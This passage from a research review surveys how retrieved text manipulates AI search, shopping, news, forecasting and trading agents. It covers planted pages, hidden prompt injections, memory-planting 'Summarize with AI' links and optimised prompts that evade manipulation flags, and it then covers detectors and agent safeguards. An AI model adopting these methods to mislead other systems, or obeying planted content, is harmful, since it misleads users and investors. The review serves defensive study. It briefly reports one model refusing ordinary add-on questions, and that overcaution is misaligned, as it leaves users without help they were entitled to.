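Systems differ a lot in how they select from the text they retrieve. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) compares three open-source tools that research a question and write a report. One, STORM, joins the retrieved texts and cuts the result off at 4,000 words. Another, OmniThink, splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three most similar to the section it is writing.

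### Optimisation in the open

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing a page so that AI answers are more likely to use or cite it. Much of it is ordinary editing, such as publishing annual reports as HTML, which ChatGPT cites more often than PDFs. It becomes concealed manipulation when the publisher hides something readers need to know to judge the page, such as who wrote it, that one person runs several apparently unrelated sites, or that a link contains an instruction to the assistant.

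The term "generative engine optimization" comes from *GEO*, by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 a question and the top five Google results, rewrote one of the five, and measured how much of the answer cited it, giving extra weight to earlier sentences. An unedited page's share was 19.3 percent, close to the 20 percent expected if all five pages were cited equally. Adding quotations raised the share to 27.2 percent and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent, while stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7 percent. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, adding quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1 percent.

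These gains reduce the visibility of other pages. When all five pages added citations, the page that Google ranked fifth became 115 percent more visible and the top page became 30 percent less visible. Some of the edits also changed what the pages said. One published example adds a 70 percent rise in robot use to an article that had given no figure. If the rewriting model invented that number, the page gained visibility by misinforming people.

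The experiment also didn't test whether the rewritten page would have been found. *GEO* held the retrieved pages fixed, and according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most later studies do the same. A rewrite could count as a success in such a test even if it would make the page drop out of the search results.

#### Product listings

Success is easier to measure with shopping assistants because they often return a ranked list. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 shopping requests, each with ten Amazon listings, and had an LLM rewrite one listing per request. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then ranked the ten products before and after the rewrite.

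Listings written by GPT-5 with a one-sentence instruction to make them rank higher rose 0.56 places on average, while those written by GPT-4o-mini fell 0.36. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, 11 of 15 style prompts based on common marketing advice did worse than the one-sentence instruction, and making the listing sound like an advertisement lowered it by 1.8 places. A model then improved the prompts by trial and error. The prompts converged on factual, well-organised text that matched what buyers ask for, but even the best raised listings only about 0.3 places on average, which was less than the gain from choosing a better writing model.

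Bagga and colleagues also tested manipulative rewrites, such as fake awards and invented reviews, on ranking models that they had told to mark down misleading listings. Overt manipulation usually lowered a listing's rank. When they optimised a prompt full of superlatives to avoid detection, the share of listings that GPT-5 flagged fell from 100 percent to under 8 percent, and the average change in rank went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52. Because the text had become sober and factual in tone, the team concluded that the models rank better content higher, but a model given only the listing can't check whether a plausible battery life is true. The low flag rate shows that the text no longer looked manipulative, which could also be the case for carefully written false claims.

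### LANCE and the ranking of news

News apps also rank text by machine, usually with recommender systems that predict what each user will click. In *LANCE*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite articles so that these systems would rank them higher. They first had GPT-4o rewrite 3,000 articles in various styles, tones and personas. They recorded which versions rose into the top ranks and which did not, then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B to write more like the successful ones.

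They tested it on 300 other articles from a Microsoft News collection of about 65,000, using three recommenders.

| Recommender | Average rank before | Average rank after | Exposure in users' top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 21,001 | 18,125 | 2.7 times as high |
| NRMS | 20,970 | 18,677 | 3.7 times as high |
| LSTUR | 20,811 | 19,375 | About twice as high |

Readers are about as unlikely to see an article ranked 18,125th as one ranked 21,001st, so the exposure column matters more than the ranks. It suggests that a minority of rewrites did very well, although exposure started low. The training was essential, since GPT-4o's rewrites without it worsened the average rank on all three systems. A model trained on one recommender's rankings also improved ranks on the other two, so an attacker may not need access to the target system.

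Negative and neutral rewrites succeeded more often than positive ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that bad news arouses curiosity and attracts clicks. But nobody clicked in the experiment, so the recommenders must have learned any such preference from earlier readers. The researchers told the models to preserve each article's meaning, but checked this mainly with automatic similarity scores and GPT-4o as a judge. A calm health story with an alarming new headline could pass both checks and still mislead readers.

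### Planted recommendations

Visibility is a poor measure of harm because an assistant can cite a page and still reject its claims. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) counted only answers that recommended the attacker's product or service. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the ten search results with planted pages.

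| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Claim in the search snippet only | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

As in Wang and Saxena's trading tests, false evidence worked far better than instructions. The choice of model mattered even more. Overall success rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8 percent. These rates don't count partial influence, and in 15 percent of the failed attacks that used pages citing one another, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

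A model that resists one kind of planted recommendation may accept another. When asked which add-on to install in an AI agent, GPT-5.4-mini accepted an invented one in 17 of 18 cases. Claude accepted none, but a system can achieve that score by refusing to help. Claude also failed to give a useful answer to any of ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent, when nobody had planted anything.

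Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages would reach the top ten. Zhang and colleagues measured retrieval, using pages that the research tools already retrieved. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads, made up 17 to 23 percent of the retrieved addresses, and the same few appeared repeatedly for differently worded questions. In a simulation that left the live web unchanged, the team added a sentence of about 13 words, naming an invented business or product, to the search snippet of one such page. With Co-STORM, a version of STORM in which several agents discuss the topic, the altered snippet was retrieved in 60.6 percent of runs, and 30.7 percent of all reports mentioned the invented business or product.

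The risk depended on the topic and the system. When a tool retrieved the altered text, its reports mentioned an invented roadside assistance company at least two-thirds of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30 percent of the time. All three tools used GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Commercial systems may differ, and the researchers could examine only the citations those systems produced. Publicly editable pages made up 12.1 percent of citations in Gemini Deep Research but 0.4 percent in OpenAI's equivalent.

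### Links that ask an assistant to remember

A publisher can skip the search stages if users bring the text to the assistant. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations.

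Microsoft's security researchers found the cases by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that marketers promote as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

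This is prompt injection, but unlike most, the prefilled request arrives in the user's own turn instead of on a web page, so the assistant has good reason to obey it. If the assistant saves the company's claim about itself, it may later treat that claim as the user's preference.

Microsoft did not report whether these buttons led assistants to recommend any of the companies more often. It used a fictional website to demonstrate that an assistant could save such a memory, and said that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The sample also does not show how many people clicked the buttons, or how common they are on websites that nobody linked to by email. Researchers could measure the effect by asking the same questions from accounts with and without the saved sentence, and counting how often the assistant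 recommends the company in each case.

### When several articles have one author

People reasonably trust a claim more when several sources report it. In terms of probability, each independent report multiplies the odds of the claim by some factor L:

odds after n independent reports = odds before × Lⁿ

If a claim has a 15 percent chance of being true and each independent report triples the odds, one report raises the probability to 35 percent and five raise it to 98 percent. But if one person wrote all five, the other four add almost nothing, and the probability should stay at about 35 percent. A model that can't identify who wrote the reports may treat all five as independent confirmation.

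Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested this kind of attack on LLMs that forecast events from news. They used 500 questions with known outcomes and 17.4 million news articles, and let the software retrieve only articles collected before the forecast date. They then added invented articles favouring one outcome. As controls, they also ran the forecasts with no added articles and with five balanced articles.

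In the main test of how many planted articles it takes to push one forecaster towards "yes", one article moved 56 percent of the forecasts that had been below 50 percent above that mark, five moved 74 percent and ten moved 89 percent. Five balanced articles also moved 30 percent, because these models raise their estimates when they read almost anything relevant, so the slant itself accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. In one case, five articles raised the estimated chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15 to 95 percent, though it did not.

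Stricter selection raised the share of planted articles. One forecaster kept only highly relevant articles, up to five instead of ten. Planted articles passed this filter more easily than real news because they were written for the question. They made up 3.7 of the five articles kept, compared with 4.1 of ten in the looser version.

The three forecasters were weak to begin with. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all had larger errors than a constant forecast of 15 percent, the share of events that happened. Planting articles in favour of "no" made two of them slightly more accurate. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be harder to influence.

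Changing the claimed publisher from an obscure site to a major news agency made no difference. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where a report comes from. But the model makes its forecast from bullet-point summaries of the articles, which may have left out the publisher's name.

Their test also doesn't isolate the illusion in the title, because more articles also take up more of the input and are more likely to rank first. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeating one institutional page two or three times barely changed the success rate. Adding pages that looked like different kinds of source raised it from 39 percent with one page to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Agreement between pages that look independent is therefore a safeguard only if somebody checks where they got their information.

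### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of large-scale planting is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read the sites, and in March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued that their real audience was chatbots. According to its report, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 percent of the time. NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

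Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers attributed the references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, topics on which reliable pages are so scarce that a search returns whatever is available.

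Much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent may come from the choice of questions. As The Decoder explains, NewsGuard asked about 15 false stories that the network had spread, which makes the network's pages more likely to turn up. GDI's October 2026 audit went further by using topics with little mainstream coverage. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers, often without rebutting them. None of these rates estimates how often an ordinary user would see Russian propaganda.

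Stronger evidence of intent has emerged about a different organisation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks. At least three such sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents show that Russian operators want to influence chatbots, but not that they succeed.

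The two explanations are compatible. Someone may plant a bad page deliberately, and an assistant may then retrieve it because a data void leaves few better pages to find. Inventing a scandal also creates a data void, because journalists have not yet written about it. To separate the effects, auditors could ask an assistant about a new false story, wait until fact-checkers publish a rebuttal, and ask again. If the false answers disappear, scarcity was the main problem. If they persist even though the rebuttal appears in the search results, the number or wording of the planted pages is probably outweighing it.

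## Detecting text written to mislead machines

No single check finds every kind of manipulation, because each creates a different mismatch. Hidden text makes a file's contents differ from the page it displays. Slanted text can make a model's judgment depend on order or phrasing that shouldn't matter. A false claim conflicts with events outside the document, and the document itself may look normal.

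### Comparing the page with the extracted text

The most direct test for hidden text is to read the document twice, once as software does and once as a person would. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that does this for PDFs and web pages. The tool extracts the text and looks for passages that resemble instructions to a model. For each one, it makes an image of the smallest part of the page that should contain the passage and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images. Words that appear in the extracted text but not in the image are hidden, regardless of the method used to hide them.

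PhantomLint found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, mostly CVs and research papers. It also raised three alarms, all false, among 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference, a false-positive rate of 0.092 percent. The perfect detection rate is less informative, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching Google for typical phrases, some of which are also on the tool's list. PhantomLint would probably miss the hidden phrase about losses and layoffs that Rizvani and colleagues added to headlines, because the phrase contains no instruction. A fund could compare all the text instead of only suspicious passages, but every OCR mistake would then raise an alarm.

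Checking only a PDF's extracted text works much less well than also checking its internal structure, such as text colour and position. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that received only the extracted text, caught 25 percent of the injected files in the test set. A detector that also used the internal structure caught 971 of 973. It wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4 percent. The reported accuracy implies that nearly all of these false alarms were among the 973 harmless files designed to closely resemble the injected ones, so the rate for that group was about 8 percent.

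The structural detector had an advantage over PromptGuard because it was trained on files from the same generator. The team also tested it on messages spelled out by initial letters, a type of attack left out of its training. In that test, it ranked the injected file above its harmless match only 42 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

A program can detect look-alike letters and invisible characters by comparing the raw text with a cleaned copy and raising an alert if they differ, as *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends. NFKC, a standard cleaning method that converts variant characters to a common form, does not change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike attacks succeeded 41 percent of the time with or without NFKC, so software also needs a table of look-alikes.

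Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested text cleaning on nine detectors of AI-written text. Cleaning restored 97 percent of documents exactly after the researchers added zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page. Replacing look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs brought the detectors back to roughly their normal performance. The Unicode standard's much longer table replaced more of the substituted letters, but it led four detectors to flag more human text as AI-written. Deleting every zero-width character can also damage emoji and Indic scripts, according to *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026). An alert is therefore not proof of bad intent, although a company name that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters within one word is hard to explain innocently.

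Filing systems also run automated checks. Since 16 March 2026, EDGAR has suspended filings with incorrect or incomplete fee data instead of only issuing a warning (Wilson Sonsini, *Remember to Double-Check Filing Fee Exhibits*, 2026). That check covers data fields, not whether the text is visible or true. Galileu, the Brazilian courts' AI tool, identified a hidden command in a petition, which is closer to what investors would need.

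### Changing the order or wording

If a company has arranged its 10-K to get a favorable judgment from a model, rearranging the document should change that judgment. Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. They make a change whose correct effect they know in advance and check whether the output matches. In this case, the correct effect is no change in the judgment. *SANE* (2026) applies the idea to LLMs that grade text, and CFA Institute advises investors to vary the framing, the order of the data and the model.

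But a model's answer often changes with the order of the text it reads, even when nobody has manipulated that text. In tests reported by Columbia Business School, AI tools chose the first option listed 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected of an unbiased tool. In a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) posted on X, models compared two versions of a story in both orders, and the median model reversed its verdict in 45 percent of decisive cases. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found strong order effects when models compared résumés. These models were choosing between options rather than rating a single filing, but one changed verdict is still weak evidence of manipulation.

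A better test is to have a model score the filing in its original order and in 20 random orders. If the original order were no more flattering than the others, it would get the highest of the 21 scores only about 5 percent of the time. Most 10-Ks follow the same sequence, which may flatter every company, so an investor should run the test on competitors' filings as well. Averaging the scores also reduces the bias, whether or not the company intended it. In the Columbia tests, combining answers to several randomised prompts brought the 63 percent down to almost exactly 50.

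Paraphrasing works similarly. Another model restates the filing in plain language, and a large drop in the score suggests that the original wording had raised it. But the paraphrase may add its own slant. Shill and Nandi found that a paraphrasing tool made human text look more like AI text to detectors, so a fair test would also paraphrase comparable filings. Software can change a Cyrillic letter back, but it can't recover what the company might otherwise have written, because it can't tell which word a synonym replaced.

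Analysts can also compare tone with reported figures. They could estimate from many companies how positive an MD&A usually is for a given change in profit, cash flow and debt, then look for companies whose MD&A is much more positive than is usual for their results. (Bar-Hava's AI-MEX builds a cruder version of this into a single score.) Managers may have good reasons for optimism that aren't in the accounts yet, such as a new contract, so a gap justifies a closer reading but doesn't show deception.

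Disagreement between models is weaker evidence of manipulation, since Boustanifar and Mansouri found plenty of it in ordinary earnings calls. Models disagree less often about sentiment, so disagreement there is more informative, but wording that sways every model in the same direction won't produce any. None of these studies measures how often such tests catch a deliberately slanted filing.

### Why wording can't show whether a report is true

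Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, tested whether LLMs could recognise false financial news without looking anything up. They had GPT-4.1 make small changes to real news items, such as altering a number, reversing a direction or inventing a cause, and experts checked the resulting 1,826 pairs. Fourteen models then judged single paragraphs as true or false. The best model was right 53.6 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The errors included accepting a Reuters-style story about McDonald's with invented figures.

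When given the original alongside the altered version, 11 of the 14 models identified the type of change correctly at least 85 percent of the time. The comparison clearly helps, but this task was also easier because it made clear that one version was false.

Models trained on the benchmark do much better. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, fine-tuned models on labelled paragraphs and got 96.3 percent right in a competition based on the same benchmark, again without outside references. The fakes they missed were concentrated among stories that had not appeared in the training data in either their true or false version. The models may therefore have learned about particular stories, or they may have learned the habits of GPT-4.1, which wrote the false versions. In either case, the high score would not show that false news in general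 has detectable wording.

Hoang and Nguyen reject memorisation as the explanation, but they agree that a changed number leaves almost no linguistic clue. In one of their examples, the false headline gives the rise in Hilton's shares as 0.6 percent instead of 11.2 percent, and it reads as well as the true one.

Wang and Saxena make a more general argument. Let D(x) be a filter that equals 1 if it flags a text x and 0 if it doesn't, using only the text itself. A false report that police have arrested a chief executive can have the same grammar, vocabulary and level of detail as a genuine one. The two differ only in whether the arrest happened, and that is a fact about the world, not a property of the text. If false and genuine reports look alike to the filter, it must flag both equally often:

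P(D = 1 | false) = P(D = 1 | genuine)

A filter strict enough to block 90 percent of such fakes would also block 90 percent of similar genuine reports.

The argument applies to filters that judge a single item by its content before anyone has verified it. It also depends on how much false and genuine reports overlap, which has to be measured. A filter may still catch clumsy fakes, fakes in one model's recognisable style, or claims that contradict information the model already has, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

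The argument doesn't apply to checks that use outside information. An agent can compare a claimed price movement with its own market data. It can also look for provenance, meaning verifiable information about who issued a text and whether anyone altered it. If a press release announces a takeover, a matching filing on EDGAR is good evidence that the company made the announcement, as long as outsiders can't file in its name. The updated page for the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual* (2023) describes changes to filers' access and account management that began in March 2025.

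Provenance shows where a statement came from but not whether it is true, since a company can sign a false statement. A journalist's genuine scoop about a company won't have the company's signature, so to verify it an agent needs reports from outlets that got their information independently.

### When false items are rare

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 news items are false, and a detector catches 90 percent of the false items but also flags 5 percent of the genuine ones. It would flag 90 false items and 4,995 genuine ones.

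- It catches 90 of the 100 false items.
- It wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine items.
- It raises 5,085 alerts in total, of which 90, or 1.8 percent, are correct.

Someone checking the alerts would have to clear about 55 genuine items for each deceptive one. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.09 percent.

PhantomLint's measured false-alarm rate is about that low. If one document in 1,000 contained a hidden prompt, roughly half of PhantomLint's alerts would be correct, compared with about 2 percent of those from Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector. The estimate for PhantomLint is uncertain because it is based on three false alarms, and the true rate could be almost three times as high.

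Fraud detection has the same problem with false alarms. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven models for predicting corporate fraud. Even the best raised more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they caught.

A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector with the same accuracy examined the 5,085 alerts, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 81 correct and about 250 false alerts would remain, so about a quarter would be correct. A second filter that reads the same text would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, whereas a call to the company probably wouldn't repeat them.

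### Comparing detectors fairly

Any detector can catch more false items by flagging more of everything, so a catch rate means little without a false-positive rate. A detector that caught 70 percent of the false items in the example but wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of genuine ones would raise 170 alerts, 41 percent of them correct. Many users would prefer it to the one that catches 90 percent. To find out which is better at telling false items from genuine ones, a tester has to adjust both to the same false-positive rate and then compare their catch rates.

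*CrackedPDFs* compares PromptGuard with a structural detector at different false-alarm rates. PromptGuard caught 25 percent of attacks and the structural detector caught nearly all of them, but PromptGuard's reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of harmless files, half the structural detector's rate. At equal false-alarm rates, the structural detector would probably still catch more attacks, but by a smaller margin.

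Summary scores can also mislead. A common one, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random AI-written text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one. When Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on paraphrased AI texts, AUROC rose for five of them. But at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary human texts, all nine caught fewer AI texts. For one detector, Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while the share of AI texts caught at that threshold fell from 74 to 68 percent.

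The genuine items in a test also need to have the irregularities found in real text. When Shill and Nandi added zero-width characters to human texts, one detector flagged 98 percent of them at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent. Testers who altered only the AI texts would have missed these false positives and concluded that the detector had improved.

Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences by how many attacks still succeed at a fixed false-positive rate on realistic news. They would consider a text-only filter a material improvement if it halved the attack success rate while blocking no more than 5 percent of genuine items. But an agent that reads thousands of headlines could still lose a lot of genuine news at that rate.

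### Style, intent and adaptation

Detectors that rely on style can wrongly flag good writing. The detector in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* labelled 76.3 percent of human-written research abstracts as AI-written, apparently because they were formal. A much stricter threshold removed these errors, but the detector then caught only 1.2 percent of AI texts. Annual reports are also formal, so a detector could flag a company's report for being clearly organised and using consistent terms.

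Detectors are also prone to wrongly flagging short texts and the work of second-language writers. RADAR, another detector in Shill and Nandi's study, used a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of human texts, but it flagged 61 percent of those cut to 50 words. Most headlines are shorter than that. Shill and Nandi also cite earlier work in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60 percent of English essays by non-native writers.

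Even if a detector identifies a style correctly, it can't show why the writer chose it. A lawyer might delete "late" to improve a sentiment score, to avoid a lawsuit or to fix a clumsy sentence, and the finished filing would be the same. Earlier drafts, emails or records of someone testing versions on a model would be much better evidence of intent.

Writers who can study a detector can also adapt to it. PhantomLint's code is public, and its default list contains only ten phrases, so a differently worded instruction might pass. Synonyms can also help text evade detection. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in AI-written texts with synonyms, Binoculars caught 30 percent of the texts, down from 74 percent, although their meaning had changed little by an automatic measure.

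Secrecy may slow this adaptation, but it also prevents honest companies from learning why software flagged them. It is safer to publish a test that a writer can pass only by fixing the problem. For example, if a company knows that an investor compares every word in the file with the visible page, it can avoid an alert by moving the hidden words onto the page, where people can read them.

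## Designing agents that act safely on untrusted text

No detector catches every manipulated text, so developers should limit the harm that an agent reading news or web pages can do when something false gets through. They can add safeguards at six points between the agent receiving a document and sending an order to a broker.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
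| Clean the input | Hidden text, look-alike letters | False news in plain sight |
| Separate instructions from data | Many prompt injections | Invented evidence |
| Verify the issuer | Impersonation | False statements by the real issuer |
| Seek independent corroboration | A false story with one source | A story that several outlets copied |
| Carry uncertainty forward | Large trades on doubtful claims | False claims that look certain |
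| Limit the action | Large losses, whatever the cause | Small wrong trades |

### Cleaning the input

Cleaning the text ensures that the model receives only what a person would see, with look-alike letters converted to standard ones. If the file and the visible page differ, the software can hold the document for a person to check instead of silently deleting the evidence.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a review of academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena (2026) also recommend removing phrases that look like commands to a model. This can damage genuine text. An article about prompt injection, for example, might lose the examples it discusses. The filter would also miss a false report that a chief executive has been arrested, because the report contains no such phrases.

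### Separating instructions from data

Besides training a model to favor marked instructions over outside text, developers can limit the harm from a successful injection by splitting the work between models. For example, one model with no tools reads a news article and fills in a fixed form with the company, event, date and source. Ordinary code checks the form and passes it to a second model, which can propose trades but never sees the article. A hidden command to sell everything might still corrupt an entry in the form, but the model that reads the command can't place an order.

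Training alone does not reliably stop models from following planted instructions. In tests that Wang and Saxena cite, instructions planted in outside content succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 27 percent against GPT-5.3-Codex and 30 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate study, adaptive attacks succeeded 63 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. The two sets of tests used different models, and neither involved trading, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide.

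A defense can look strong when its developers test it only on a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defense, tries many attacks and keeps whatever works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, cited in Wang and Saxena's study of false news, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks got past many defenses against prompt injection. A developer should therefore expect some injections to succeed and restrict what the model can do afterwards.

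Some published systems lack such restrictions. The review found that two of them, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run model-written code on the operator's computer without isolating it. An injected headline could therefore do more damage in these systems than causing a bad trade.

### Verifying the issuer

Suppose an agent reads a press release in a manufacturer's name saying that its largest customer has renewed a contract. The agent could refuse to trade unless the company had signed the release or filed the same news on EDGAR. This would protect it from an outsider's forgery, but the company itself could still lie, as Enron did in its accounts.

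An agent has to check who made a claim as well as the channel that carried it. Mark Jakob's fake Emulex release reached investors through a genuine distributor, and the false report of explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's real account. Wang and Saxena think a check of the source label would probably have passed both. They think it would probably also have passed a 2022 tweet in Eli Lilly's name and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, two hoaxes that spread through fake verified accounts.

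They also replayed these hoaxes to three models, each managing 300 shares of a stock. GPT-5.6-luna nearly always held its shares after the White House and Pentagon reports, usually explaining that the reports needed confirmation, but in every run it sold everything after the fake press release. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28 percent of decisions when the White House tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It sold in 96 percent when the tweet said "the President" instead. A model's own caution is therefore a poor substitute for checking the issuer, especially when the hoax is new.

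An agent that acts only on signed statements will also miss genuine news. If a journalist revealed that the manufacturer had faked its sales, the agent would hold the stock until the company admitted it.

### Seeking independent corroboration

An agent can learn about the faked sales sooner if it accepts a second source that got the information independently. Two outlets that copied the same press release count as one source. Market data can help too. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a summary of price history made false Bitcoin news somewhat less effective. But an agent can learn little from past prices about an arrest that happened last night.

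Wang and Saxena simulated many agents holding the same thinly traded stock. Each agent had 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, following the choices the researchers had measured for real models. A fake headline about an SEC investigation then reached nearly all of them. With 400 agents, the price fell by at least 5 percent in every run.

No crash occurred when agents waited for a second source, but the researchers had guaranteed this result by giving the fake headline no second source. The tests in which the check sometimes failed are more informative. When it failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the price still crashed in 88 percent of runs. A check that protects most customers may therefore not protect the market they trade in.

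The main drawback is delay, because a real scoop has only one source at first. A program that trades on the first reaction to a headline can't wait for a second report. But TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, already takes more than four minutes per decision, so another minute would make little difference. In the Emulex case, waiting would have helped, since the price recovered most of its losses within hours.

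### Dividing the work between agents

Some developers seek a second opinion inside the system by dividing the decision between several agents. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three such structures:

- Chain: a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader.
- Star: separate analysts for company fundamentals, price indicators and sentiment report to an aggregator, which reports to a trader.
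- Debate: three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and a trader acts on the full record.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers tested five false or slanted texts on eight stocks and ran each combination five times, for 200 runs per structure. They first counted an attack as successful if the final action differed from what the single agent would have done without the attack. But a structure that makes different decisions even without an attack could get a misleading score, so they rescored each structure against its own decisions without an attack.

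| Structure | Success against the single agent's normal decisions | Success against the structure's own |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 9.5% |
| Debate | 74% | 83.5% |

Wang and Saxena's explanation is that the star's aggregator compares the false story with the other analysts' assessments and the real price indicators. The trader then receives a hedged summary and usually does nothing. The star doesn't remove the false story, which appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until the trader saw what looked like agreement.

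The drop from 75 to 9 percent is large, but the sample is small. The star's 12 percent success rate for invented events is five of 40 runs, which could all have come from one stock. Its normal decisions matched the single agent's on all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade, so the test could easily miss a slight reluctance to trade.

The test also included no important genuine news, so a star that ignored a real arrest as readily as a false one would have scored just as well. The researchers could check for this by giving each structure matched pairs of true and false reports and counting how often it acts on the true ones. The star's analysts all read the same news feed, so their agreement is not independent corroboration.

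#### Negative posts about Apple

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, gave the attacker less freedom, allowing it only to add negative social media posts about Apple. They ran several structures on data from November 2021 and varied the attacker's share of the posts the system read. The table shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points, when that share was 75 percent.

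| Structure | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.4 | −4.7 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| One coordinator looks for good news, one for bad | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Three coordinators, each comparing two kinds of source | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The last structure has an advantage because one of its coordinators apparently read only news and company fundamentals, so the social media posts barely changed its forecast. The evidence for separating good news from bad is weaker. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack shifted the final forecast of the system that did this about as much as it shifted a single coordinator's, although the loss was smaller.

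Results from one stock in one month also can't show that a structure would generally protect an investor. Apple's shares rose that November, so the pessimistic posts cost the agent money, but they might have saved it money in a falling market.

#### A less favorable comparison

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, concluded that no structure is inherently robust. Their tests covered Bitcoin and four large technology stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. One attack replaced a tenth of the news articles with invented ones. They counted only decisions that changed to the action the attacker wanted.

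| Structure | GPT-4.1, "sell" | GPT-4.1, "buy" | Qwen3, "sell" | Qwen3, "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three analysts | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Analysts work in sequence | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| Analysts report to one decision agent | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

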